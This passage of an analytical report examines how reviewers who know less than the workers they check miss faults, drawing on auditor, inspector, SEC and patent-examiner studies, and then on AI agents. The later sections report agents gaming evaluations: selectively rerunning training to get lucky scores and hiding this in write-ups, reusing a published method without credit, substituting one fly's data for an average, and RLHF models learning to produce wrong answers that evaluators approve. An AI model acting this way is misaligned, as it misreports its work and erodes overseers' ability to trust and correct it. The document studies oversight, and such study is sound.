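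The participants were graduate students who had worked at least one busy season at an accounting firm. They had to resolve differences between a client's records and what the client's customers said. An accounting professional played the controller, the client's head of accounting, who had information they might need. Each participant decided whether to go and ask the controller.

When the controller was about as young and inexperienced as the participant, 83% of participants went to ask, compared with 35% when the controller was older and more experienced. Having the senior controller also try to make the participant feel foolish made no further difference. Allowing participants to ask by email raised the share from 35% to 69%.

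The auditors who held back collected less evidence and reached worse conclusions. They also tended to document their work vaguely, so a supervisor would have had trouble seeing that anything was missing. In the three-step formula, the item still counts as covered but the detection rate falls, and the next reviewer has to rely on the same vague file.

Age, experience and knowledge changed together in this experiment, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the knowledge gap alone. The email result suggests that a good part of the effect came from social discomfort. A reviewer who types questions to an AI agent may feel less discomfort, though people also avoid asking a question when they suspect they won't understand the answer.

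### Training and experience among inspectors

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill studied auditors who visit factories for foreign buyers to look for child labor, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations. Their data covered 16,795 audits by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. Because every factory had at least two audits, they could compare different teams at the same factory. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so the better auditors didn't systematically get the worse factories.

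The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Each additional training course taken by the team's best-trained member added 0.14, so seven more courses added about one violation. The useful training covered specific skills, such as how to spot a manipulated payroll. Experience also increased the number of violations recorded, though each extra year added less. The study's rounded coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would record about a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. A graduate degree made no significant difference.

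When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, the team recorded 5.9 violations instead of 6.5, a drop about equal to the benefit of four training courses. The count fell to 6.2 when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues had predicted this fall because they expected a continuing relationship to make auditors more lenient. A returning auditor also knows the site better and should find more violations, but the loss of independence outweighed that advantage here.

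The study counts the violations auditors recorded, and the true number is unknown. Better-trained teams might have seen more violations or only been stricter. Using the same kind of data, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more where auditors were highly trained, which makes it less likely that the extra violations were just paperwork.

Studies of drug inspectors show larger and less clear-cut effects. *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011) examined inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose inspectors usually can't understand a factory's processes as well as the people who run it. The paper found considerable differences between inspectors, partly due to training and experience. An earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, reports the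 size of these differences, based on more than 14,000 inspections of about 3,700 plants over 14 years.

An inspector who had done ten inspections in the past year was 20 percentage points more likely to report the most serious class of violation than one who had done five. For an inspector who had done fifteen, the difference was 24 points. Inspections from the year before that generally had no significant effect, so the advantage faded quickly.

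Training inspectors in sterilization raised the chance of a serious finding by about 26 percentage points, while training them in active ingredients lowered it by about 33. The drop may have meant fewer false alarms, if inspectors learned that some odd-looking practices were harmless. Training may also have made them more sympathetic to the manufacturers. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they contain no independent measure of which plants were at fault.

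### Tax audits that find nothing

For decades, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, lacked the technical expertise to audit large partnerships, according to GlobeSt's *IRS Crackdown on Real Estate Funds, Private Equity Stalls* (2026). These businesses, often investment or real estate firms, pass their profits through to their partners for tax purposes. One partnership can own part of another, which owns part of a third, so tracing who owes what can be very hard.

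GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) reports that the IRS audited 54 of 20,052 large partnerships for tax year 2019. If it had chosen them at random, even a perfect examiner would have caught about one faulty return in 370. On average, more than 80% of the audits for tax years 2010 to 2018 ended with no change to the return, twice the rate for large corporations. When examiners did change a return, the average adjustment was minus $264,000.

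An audit can end without a change because the examiner missed a fault, because the return was correct, or because the IRS picked the wrong return to audit. The comparison with corporations strongly suggests that examiners' skill played a part, unless partnerships are unusually honest. Selection was certainly part of the problem too. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS watchdog cites resource limits, duplication in partnership audits* describes how some returns escaped the agency's risk model because of when in the year the partnerships filed them.

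The IRS tried to close the gap by hiring and training hundreds of examiners for this work, but the early results are poor. Of 82 partnerships that its inspector general (TIGTA) reviewed, the agency had closed 36 examinations, and 92% of those ended with no change. Another 43 were still open, and examinations that find nothing are likely to close sooner, so the final share should be lower. Since then, senior leaders have left and audits have slowed. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reports that the examination rate for partnerships with at least $10 million in assets fell from 2.7% for tax year 2011 to less than 0.1% for 2023, while the number of returns more than doubled. The agency had two separate problems, in that it lacked expertise and examined too few returns.

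### The examiners who missed Madoff

Bernard Madoff paid earlier clients with later clients' money while claiming to earn steady returns by trading shares and options. He confessed in December 2008, when he ran short of money. He had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market and knew the securities business far better than most of the people the SEC sent to examine him. The SEC's Inspector General (2009) reconstructed their work in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*.

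In 1992, SEC staff looked into two accountants who were collecting money for Madoff to invest and promising high, safe returns. Examiners wanted to confirm that the shares existed. They could have asked the central depository that holds shares for American brokers, but they got its records from Madoff himself.

Harry Markopolos managed options portfolios for another firm, which asked him to match Madoff's returns. He concluded that nobody could, and from 2000 he sent the SEC a series of complaints. The 2005 complaint listed about 30 warning signs, including that Madoff's claimed strategy would have required more options than existed on the exchange.

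Other warnings led the Washington and New York offices to open separate examinations in 2003 and 2005. Neither office knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it. Both teams were fairly inexperienced and concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of his customers' orders, a familiar offense. The Washington staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for his trading data but never sent it. The New York staff contacted a bank that Madoff said he traded through, but didn't follow up when the bank replied that his account had shown no activity in the period.

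In 2006, enforcement lawyers took up Markopolos's complaint and questioned Madoff under oath. He gave them his account number at the depository, and later told the Inspector General he had assumed they would call and it would all be over. They never checked the account. On one day in January 2005, the statements of a single fund that invested with Madoff showed about $2.5 billion in shares, while his account at the depository held less than $18 million.

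The gap in expertise explains why the staff made so little of Markopolos's argument about options. But the check that would have exposed Madoff only required comparing two numbers, which took no expertise in options. The examiners didn't understand enough to see that this comparison mattered more than the questions they were asking. A checker who understands less than the worker may follow sound procedures but apply them to the wrong thing.

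Markopolos, who worked for a competitor, was as capable as Madoff. He warned the SEC, unpaid, over eight years, but the agency couldn't distinguish him from the many other people who write to regulators.

### A trader who knew the controls

Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale, had no reputation to shield him from scrutiny. He joined the bank in 2000, worked in the offices that processed and checked trades, then became a trading assistant and, in 2005, a trader. His desk was supposed to earn small profits from price differences, with every bet closely balanced by an opposite one. Kerviel instead placed very large one-sided bets and hid them with false entries. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, describes what followed.

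Staff in the control departments raised more than 70 alerts about anomalies between mid-2006 and January 2008, and Kerviel had an explanation each time. The inspectors found that control staff had generally followed their procedures but hadn't tested whether his answers were plausible, which the procedures didn't require. The manager who took over his desk in spring 2007 had no trading experience. When a derivatives exchange asked about Kerviel's activity that November, the bank passed on his explanation.

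In January 2008, a routine calculation showed an improbably large exposure to one trading partner. This time staff bypassed Kerviel and contacted the bank he had named as the other side of the trades, which knew nothing about them. Société Générale discovered bets worth about €50 billion, more than its own stock market value. It closed them within three days and lost €4.9 billion.

There is little sign that Kerviel was a better trader than his managers. His advantage was that he knew the people who checked him, the questions they asked and the answers that satisfied them. Segregation of duties offers little protection against this, because employees keep that knowledge when they change jobs. He and his checkers were probably about equally skilled, but he knew far more about his own trades, and more than 70 alerts didn't close that gap because he supplied the information himself.

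### Bringing in the missing expertise

Auditors are known to lack some of the expertise their ordinary work requires. A company's accounts may depend on how much oil lies under a field, what a complicated derivative is worth, or how long its pensioners will live. Few accountants can work these out, and the audit rules don't expect them to. PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers outside specialists whom auditors bring in for their expertise in a field other than accounting or auditing.

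The auditor has to assess the specialist's knowledge, skill and ties to the company, since an expert who depends on the company is of limited use as a check. The auditor and specialist agree in advance on what the specialist will do. Afterwards the auditor considers whether the data, methods and assumptions were suitable and whether the findings support the company's figures. If they don't, the auditor must do more work or ask the specialist to.

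Testing an estimate's assumptions takes much less skill than producing the estimate. For example, a company owes a pension payment of $100 in 20 years and must record its value today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the debt is about $38. At 4%, it is about $46, or 21% more. An auditor who couldn't build the actuary's model of life expectancy can still see that the result depends heavily on the discount rate, compare that rate with current bond yields, and ask why the company chose the higher rate.

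An auditor who brings in a specialist still has to judge the specialist. Credentials, a record of past estimates, and the availability of other specialists who could repeat the work help with that. The method also works only when somebody has noticed the gap in expertise. The SEC's examiners didn't call in an options expert, although the agency could have found one, and nobody at Société Générale thought Kerviel's questioners were at a disadvantage.

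Human organizations have never depended on workers and their assigned checkers being closely matched. The assigned checker is often behind, sometimes by enough to miss a large share of the faults. Many frauds come out because a colleague, a customer or a rival noticed something. In all these cases, though, someone else could follow the work once they looked at the right evidence. Markopolos understood options, and any clerk at the depository could have read out a balance. Hardly any workers on record have been ahead of everyone their organization could have asked.

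## When AI agents know more than their reviewers

When a checker doesn't understand the work well enough to review it, an organization can usually find someone who does. If the worker is an AI agent, that person may not exist, or may have time for only a few items. The work then has to be reviewed by someone who understands it less well than the agent does. How many faults this reviewer catches depends on how different faulty and sound work look to them.

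### How a skill gap lowers the detection rate

Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate this. Researchers developed it in the 1950s, partly to describe how radar operators tell a real echo from noise, but it also applies to review. The reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each item is. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but some correct items are oddly written and some faulty ones are neat. The reviewer rejects anything that looks more suspicious than a chosen threshold.

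The distance between the two averages, in units of that variation or noise, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = (average suspicion of faulty items − average suspicion of sound items) ÷ noise

Assume that impressions of both kinds of item follow a bell curve with the same spread. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of sound items has set the threshold 1.645 units of noise above the average sound item, so

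detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The last column of the table shows how many sound items a reviewer would have to reject to go on catching 64% of the faults.

| d′ | Faults detected with 5% false alarms | False alarms needed to detect 64% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 5% |
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 44% |

Halving d′ from 2 to 1 cuts detection by more than half. A stricter reviewer can make up for this, but would send back more sound items than most managers would tolerate for long. Suppose 45 of the earlier team's 50 daily items are sound. To catch 64% of the faults, a reviewer would send back about 2 sound items a day when d′ is 2, about 12 when it is 1, and about 20 when it is 0.5.

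A lack of skill can lower d′ in two ways. A reviewer who has never seen a certain programming technique finds all code that uses it a little strange, which adds noise to their judgments. A reviewer may also not know to look for a certain fault, such as a missing safety check, so the faulty item looks just like a sound one. Averaging the impressions of four reviewers whose mistakes are independent halves the noise, which would raise a d′ of 1 to 2, but it doesn't help with a fault that none of them can see.

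### Honest errors and work that looks right

Even a reviewer who is much less capable than the worker can often spot honest errors, such as code that crashes on an empty file. But as agents improve, they probably stop making these errors first, since they can run their own code. The remaining errors are harder to see, so a reviewer's d′ can fall from one year's agent to the next without the reviewer getting any worse.

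Work optimized to look right is a different problem, because the optimization itself makes faults harder to catch. Suppose d′ is 1 and the reviewer catches 26% of faults. An agent now writes two faulty drafts and submits the one that will look less suspicious to this reviewer. The reviewer catches the fault only if both drafts would have looked suspicious, so the catch rate falls to 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7%. With three drafts, it falls below 2%. (This assumes that the drafts vary independently and that the agent can predict the reviewer's impressions exactly.) Training a model on reviewers' approval also selects for work that looks right to them, even if the agent intends no deceit.

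Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually through an automatic scorer that imitates their ratings. The researchers compared the output of two small models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about long passages. Ten students with Python experience judged programs and could write and run tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

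| Task and scorer | Time allowed | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scorer built for the task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general-purpose scorer | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In a pilot, evaluators had written two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Some of the wrong programs it then produced passed every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied even more on tests. The share of wrong programs that evaluators detected therefore fell from about 70% to 52%, although the model had hardly improved at the task.

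Three minutes was short for the question task. A passage of about 5,000 tokens is some 3,700 words, and someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through a fifth of it in that time. Random guessing between the two options would misjudge half the answers. Evaluators already misjudged more than 40% before the model was trained with the scorer built for the task, and they misjudged 58.5% afterward. Some of these errors came from a shortage of time rather than skill, but the experiment can't separate the two.

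A more serious objection concerns the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the scorer was never given the passage an answer was about. The model was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Since it could hardly learn to answer correctly, it learned to give answers that sounded right. When they fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the scorer. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

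Given this critique, the 2024 figures are weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading work. Vaid's 2026 experiments on cheating are better evidence of how often current agents produce it. The 2024 figures are still useful evidence about how people handle misleading work, and most of the people studied handled it badly.

### Experts who judge AI research

Reviewers do much better when they know the subject thoroughly. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two research teams with papers they had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

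Both agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They objected that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence and that the writing was dense. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dropped them after testing on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

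Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they had already taken a public position in the debate over self-improving AI, and say they recruited collaborators who don't all share it.

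These reviewers had also spent months on the exact question the agent was answering, which hardly any reviewer has. Ordinary conference reviewers are much less consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A committee like that might well accept a paper that the leading experts on its subject reject without hesitation.

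Even experienced researchers see only a modest difference between better and worse research plans. For a benchmark called TASTE, Anthropic had AI safety researchers compare research proposals that a model had written. It kept 92 pairs and estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's verdict 77% of the time. A comparison combines the noise of two impressions, so the share of correct choices is Φ(d′ ÷ √2). If the benchmark's verdicts are treated as correct, 77% corresponds to a d′ of about 1. A reviewer who sees proposals one at a time and wrongly rejects 5% of the better ones would then reject only about a quarter of the worse ones. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic looked for pairs on which researchers agreed.

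Reviewers also need more than the finished write-up. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published human method they had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's achieved none of it.

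Both write-ups made the methods look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by chance. This is the two-drafts problem again: if scores vary randomly, the best of ten runs of a useless method will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also explained at length how their methods worked, though the methods had little effect and drew on existing research that the agents barely acknowledged.

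Epoch's researchers could find this out because they had the agents' working notes and knew the field, but they still had to check every result. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, later got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method from memory, without mentioning its source. A reviewer who had never read the original paper would have thought Astra invented the method.

### Where agents lead and where they don't

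Kirgis and colleagues list several evaluations in which agents beat human experts, the people who would review their work. In one, agents looked for better ways to train a small language model, and in another they used weaker models to train a stronger one. A program scored the results in both. When such an agent's next experiment seems odd to a reviewer, it may be a better idea than the reviewer's own, so reviewers raise more false alarms.

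The agents that wrote the two rejected papers showed poor research judgment, but their task was different. They had to decide for themselves whether a result was worth publishing, while an agent trying to speed up training can see from the score whether a change helped.

Programming shows a similar split. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company took five months to replace the system that stores and tracks its code. *What's the Purpose of PRs in the Age of AI?* (Bennison, 2026) points out that every engineer who worked on the new system now rates Claude as better than themselves at writing code. These are skilled people judging their own trade, but they work for the company that sells Claude and were describing a single project. Writing code less well than Claude also doesn't necessarily make them bad reviewers.

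Bennison reviews code and says he contributes less than he did a year or two ago, partly because the code is mostly good from the start. The code could have fewer problems, or he could be catching a smaller share of them. In *Anthropic's Scion*, Newman (2026) concludes from Anthropic's project that current AI is superhumanly fast but not superhumanly intelligent. If he is right, a good engineer with enough time could still follow the work.

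Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did. Knowing the subject helped, but experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. These results may understate the value of expertise, because a session counted as a success if there was evidence such as passing tests or committed code. That would include sessions with faults that the tests missed and the user didn't notice, which are the faults an expert is supposed to catch.

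Other results show that agents' abilities are still uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and research planning, by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

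Agents also make mistakes on tasks that take no expertise. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that had handled all the engineering ignored a strict limit on paper length. They also stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard. A reviewer with no special training can catch a mistake like the excess length, provided somebody asks them to check.

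A person who has solved the hard part of a problem can usually be trusted with the easy part, but it is much less safe to assume this of an agent. A reviewer who is used to checking people's work may still be tempted to leave the easy part unchecked. For the same reason, polish is a poor guide to whether an agent's work is correct.

An organization has to judge parity between its reviewers and its agents separately for each task, and sometimes for each part of a task. A person reviewing an agent's research paper may understand the code less well than the agent does but be much better at judging whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

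### What the reviewer has to know about the case

A reviewer who is skilled at the task still needs to know how the agent reached its answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, followed biologists and computer scientists who test agents on ordinary laboratory work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It produced a tidy file with averages within the permitted range.

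The agent had copied the values of one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group, instead of averaging the flies. That fly happened to be close to the average. The team found out only by going back over how the agent had worked.

This matters even when the answer is right. Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimeters a second when the light comes on. The average is 6, and five copies of the third fly's figure also average 6. But the copies don't vary, so a scientist who used them to judge how reliable the effect is would be far too confident. Anyone can compare the average with the expected range, but to notice the missing variation, a reviewer has to know that this laboratory calculates a figure for each fly first, and why.

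Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. The lead researcher could check the labels quickly by plotting the left and right legs to see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. This requires some knowledge of flies but no ability to write the agent's code. However, the check misses some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this attaches every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs without errors and the legs still alternate on the plot. A reviewer would have to know that the data passed through both languages to suspect the fault.

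So the reviewer needs two kinds of knowledge of the case. One is how the work should go and what it is for, which the laboratory knows better than the agent. The other is what happened during the run, and for that the reviewer depends on the agent's records, which can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words while trying to find which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east.

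Asking the agent for an explanation is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The control staff at Société Générale had the same trouble with Kerviel's explanations.

A laboratory could also put its own knowledge into the agent's instructions. The biologists tried this and disagreed about how far to go. With brief instructions, the agent chose more of the method itself and did slightly worse. The team's supervisor worried that full instructions would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Outside a test, supplying the solution would not be cheating, but a scientist who has to spell out every step and foresee every misreading has already done much of the work.

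Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires knowing the system, observing what it does, controlling it, and intervening in time. They find that companies put most effort into intervention, since a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. In the three-step formula, the button speeds up the response to a recognized fault but does not raise the detection rate.

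### When reviewers stop practicing

The gap can also widen because reviewers lose skills. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Several worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by leaving the coding to Claude. One engineer worried much more about this than about losing the ability to do the work alone.

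The interviews suggest how the loss might happen. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and learns how the whole system works along the way. Claude goes more or less straight to the bug, so the engineer misses both the debugging practice and the knowledge of the system that would help in reviewing the next change. One senior engineer said he could use AI safely because he usually knew what the answer should look like, which he had learned by doing the work the hard way. He thought someone early in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to learn this. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and only an experienced person would have recognized its flaw.

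Other engineers were unconcerned. One found that trying out ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed, and a third doubted that anyone would go back to programming by hand. The last two were thinking about writing code, but someone who never writes code again may still have to approve it. By the time a reviewer discovers that a skill is needed, the faulty work may already have been approved.

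These self-reports are weak evidence because the answers weren't anonymous, people with strong opinions were more likely to take part, and reviewers who no longer notice a certain kind of fault can't know they are missing it. Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Engineers were steering less, but these figures don't show whether they had become worse at it.

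The findings on the FDA's drug inspectors offer some indirect support for the worry, because the inspectors' advantage from recent practice faded quickly. But that was practice at inspecting, and an engineer who reviews an agent's code all day also gets practice at reviewing. Neither those findings nor the survey can show whether reviewing code without writing any is enough to maintain the skill. As a precaution, some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task by hand that they know Claude could handle.

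Better agents also give reviewers fewer faults to practice on. If a tenth of the team's 50 daily items are faulty, reviewers have five faults a day to find, but if only a hundredth are, they have one every two days. Passi and Singh note that people watching a very reliable agent easily become complacent. A manager may not notice this, because reviewers send back fewer items both when the agent improves and when they get worse at spotting its faults.

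## When work arrives faster than reviewers can check it

A reviewer who understands the work still needs time to read it. Organizations rarely had to plan for that time when people did the work, because people usually take longer to write a report or a program than to read one. "Code review used to work because of a happy accident of relative speed," the software engineer Addy Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026). The computer scientist Martin Monperrus says that any review "only functions when the evaluator and the producer operate at similar bandwidth". A language model can generate in seconds the few hundred lines of code that a careful developer writes in a day.

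Generation speed overstates the gap, since much of what an agent generates never becomes finished work. Epoch AI studied finished work in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It asked language models to estimate how long each accepted change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Still, somebody had to decide whether to accept what each contributor submitted on those days, which was more than an engineer without AI could have written in 24 hours.

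### From 50 items a day to 2,000

In the earlier example, reviewers read all 50 of a team's daily items, and the chance of stopping a fault was 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Suppose the team brings in agents and output rises to 2,000 items a day, but the reviewers can still read only 50 properly. They can let a queue grow, read a sample, or skim everything.

If unread items go into a queue, 39,000 are waiting after 20 working days, and the reviewers would need another 780 working days to read them. If nothing takes effect until someone has read it, the chance of stopping a fault stays at 0.63, but the organization releases only 50 items a day, the same number as before it had agents. If items take effect while they wait, the reviewers will eventually recognize the same share of faults, but years too late to prevent most of the harm.

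Reading a random sample of 50 keeps the work moving, but coverage falls to 2.5%:

0.025 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.016

If one item in a hundred is faulty, the team used to produce a fault every two days and now produces 20 a day. The reviewers still stop about one fault every three days, so the number that get past them has risen from about one a week to nearly 20 a day. A random sample of this size is more useful for estimating how often the agents go wrong than for stopping their mistakes.

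Skimming every item can stop more faults than fully reviewing a random sample, though it looks like the least responsible choice. If reviewers have 15 seconds per item where they used to have ten minutes, they can fully review only 2.5% of items. If a full review catches 70% of faults, sampling stops 1.75% of all faults (0.025 × 0.7), so skimming does better when a 15-second glance catches more than 1.75%. Such a rate seems achievable for crude errors, but much less so for the subtler ones that better agents make, or for work gamed to pass.

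Triage is a better choice than any of these. It means using the reviewers' limited time on the items most likely to be faulty. If the 50 items they read contain half of all the faults, coverage is 0.5 and the chance of stopping a fault recovers to about 0.32.

| Situation | Coverage | Detection rate | Timely response | Chance of stopping a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items a day, all read | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
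| 2,000 items, 50 read at random | 0.025 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.016 |
| 2,000 items, all skimmed, if a glance recognizes 5% of faults | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 items, 50 read after triage | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

Achieving this through triage is difficult because the selected items have to be 20 times as likely to be faulty as the average item, and whoever selects them must choose them without reading them. It is also possible only when faults are rare. If one item in ten were faulty, there would be 200 faults a day, and even with perfect selection the reviewers would see only 50 of them.

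Sorting items by the harm they could do is easier than predicting which are faulty. Osmani suggests judging a code change by its "blast radius" (what happens if it breaks), how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. Suppose a tenth of the 2,000 items account for nine-tenths of the possible harm. Reviewers who choose their 50 at random from those 200 check a quarter of them, and so cover 22.5% of the possible harm, without knowing which items are faulty. The other 1,950 items still go out unread, and the method fails if an item that looks harmless turns out to be harmful.

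### What examiners do with less time

Ordinary records rarely show how much harm skimming does, because busy reviewers may also be handling different work. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) measures the effect at the US Patent Office, which happens to vary its reviewers' time in a way that avoids this problem.

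A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The average application gets 19 hours. The patent office sets the expected hours by technology and by the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15%. For an application about artificial intelligence, a GS-7 examiner has 45.1 hours and a GS-14 examiner has 23.4. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners don't get easier ones.

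Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner with their own earlier record. Examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. Their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after allowing for years of experience. The grant rate across all applications was 68%. With less time, examiners found fewer of the relevant earlier documents themselves. They also rejected fewer applications as obvious, an objection that takes especially long to prepare because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents.

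Senior examiners might grant more patents because they are better at recognizing applications that deserve them. Frakes and Wasserman tested this by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar and the offices spend more on each application. Inventions that received American patents after a promotion cut the examiner's time were less likely to receive patents there, which suggests that some of the extra grants were mistakes. The last two promotions also free examiners from needing a colleague's signature, which could also explain the rise in grants. But grant rates had already risen at the earlier promotions, where only the time changed as far as Frakes and Wasserman could establish.

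The errors go in one direction because the law requires an examiner who can't give reasons for rejecting an application to grant it, so running out of time leads to approval. Examiners also have production quotas, so they can't let the queue grow. A software company can instead require approval before any code goes live. Its reviewers may then fall behind when they are short of time, at least until someone presses them to hurry.

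Patent examiners' time per application fell by about half over several promotions. Reviewers who skimmed 2,000 items instead of reading 50 would have a fortieth of the time for each, a much larger cut than any in the patent data.

### Code review in 2026

Software companies are the best place to see which of these responses organizations choose, because they adopted agents early and their systems record when each change was submitted and who approved it. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague has to approve before they are added to the main code.

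Monperrus expects review to fail under this pressure as reviewers burn out, cut corners and finally rubber-stamp the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which he cites as his own, similarly argues that having agents write code for mandatory human review is unstable, and that the review then delays delivery while giving only the appearance of assurance.

The largest study of the question, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), finds a great deal of delay but little sign of collapse. It uses records of code, project tasks and calendars from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't. This identifies the effect of the tools only if the two groups would have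 changed in the same way without them. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the timing of adoption depends partly on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with a firm's growth.

Their August version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the November results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

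| Change after a firm adopts AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Project tasks completed | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The August estimates had ruled out a rise in completed tasks of more than 12%, so the newer figure is a real revision. Better agents in the added months or the change in the set of firms may explain it. In both versions, firms wrote much more code than they turned into finished work.

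The difference was in review, where the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%, according to the November figures. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, the review itself took 58.5% longer, and reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments on each change. If there are 35.7% more pull requests and each takes 56.1% longer to approve, then the queue at these firms holds about twice as many at any moment (1.357 × 1.561 ≈ 2.1).

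They also moved people into review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on review rose by 43.4%, while labor spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Lines of code rose by 44%, so reviewers had about as much time for each line as before. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

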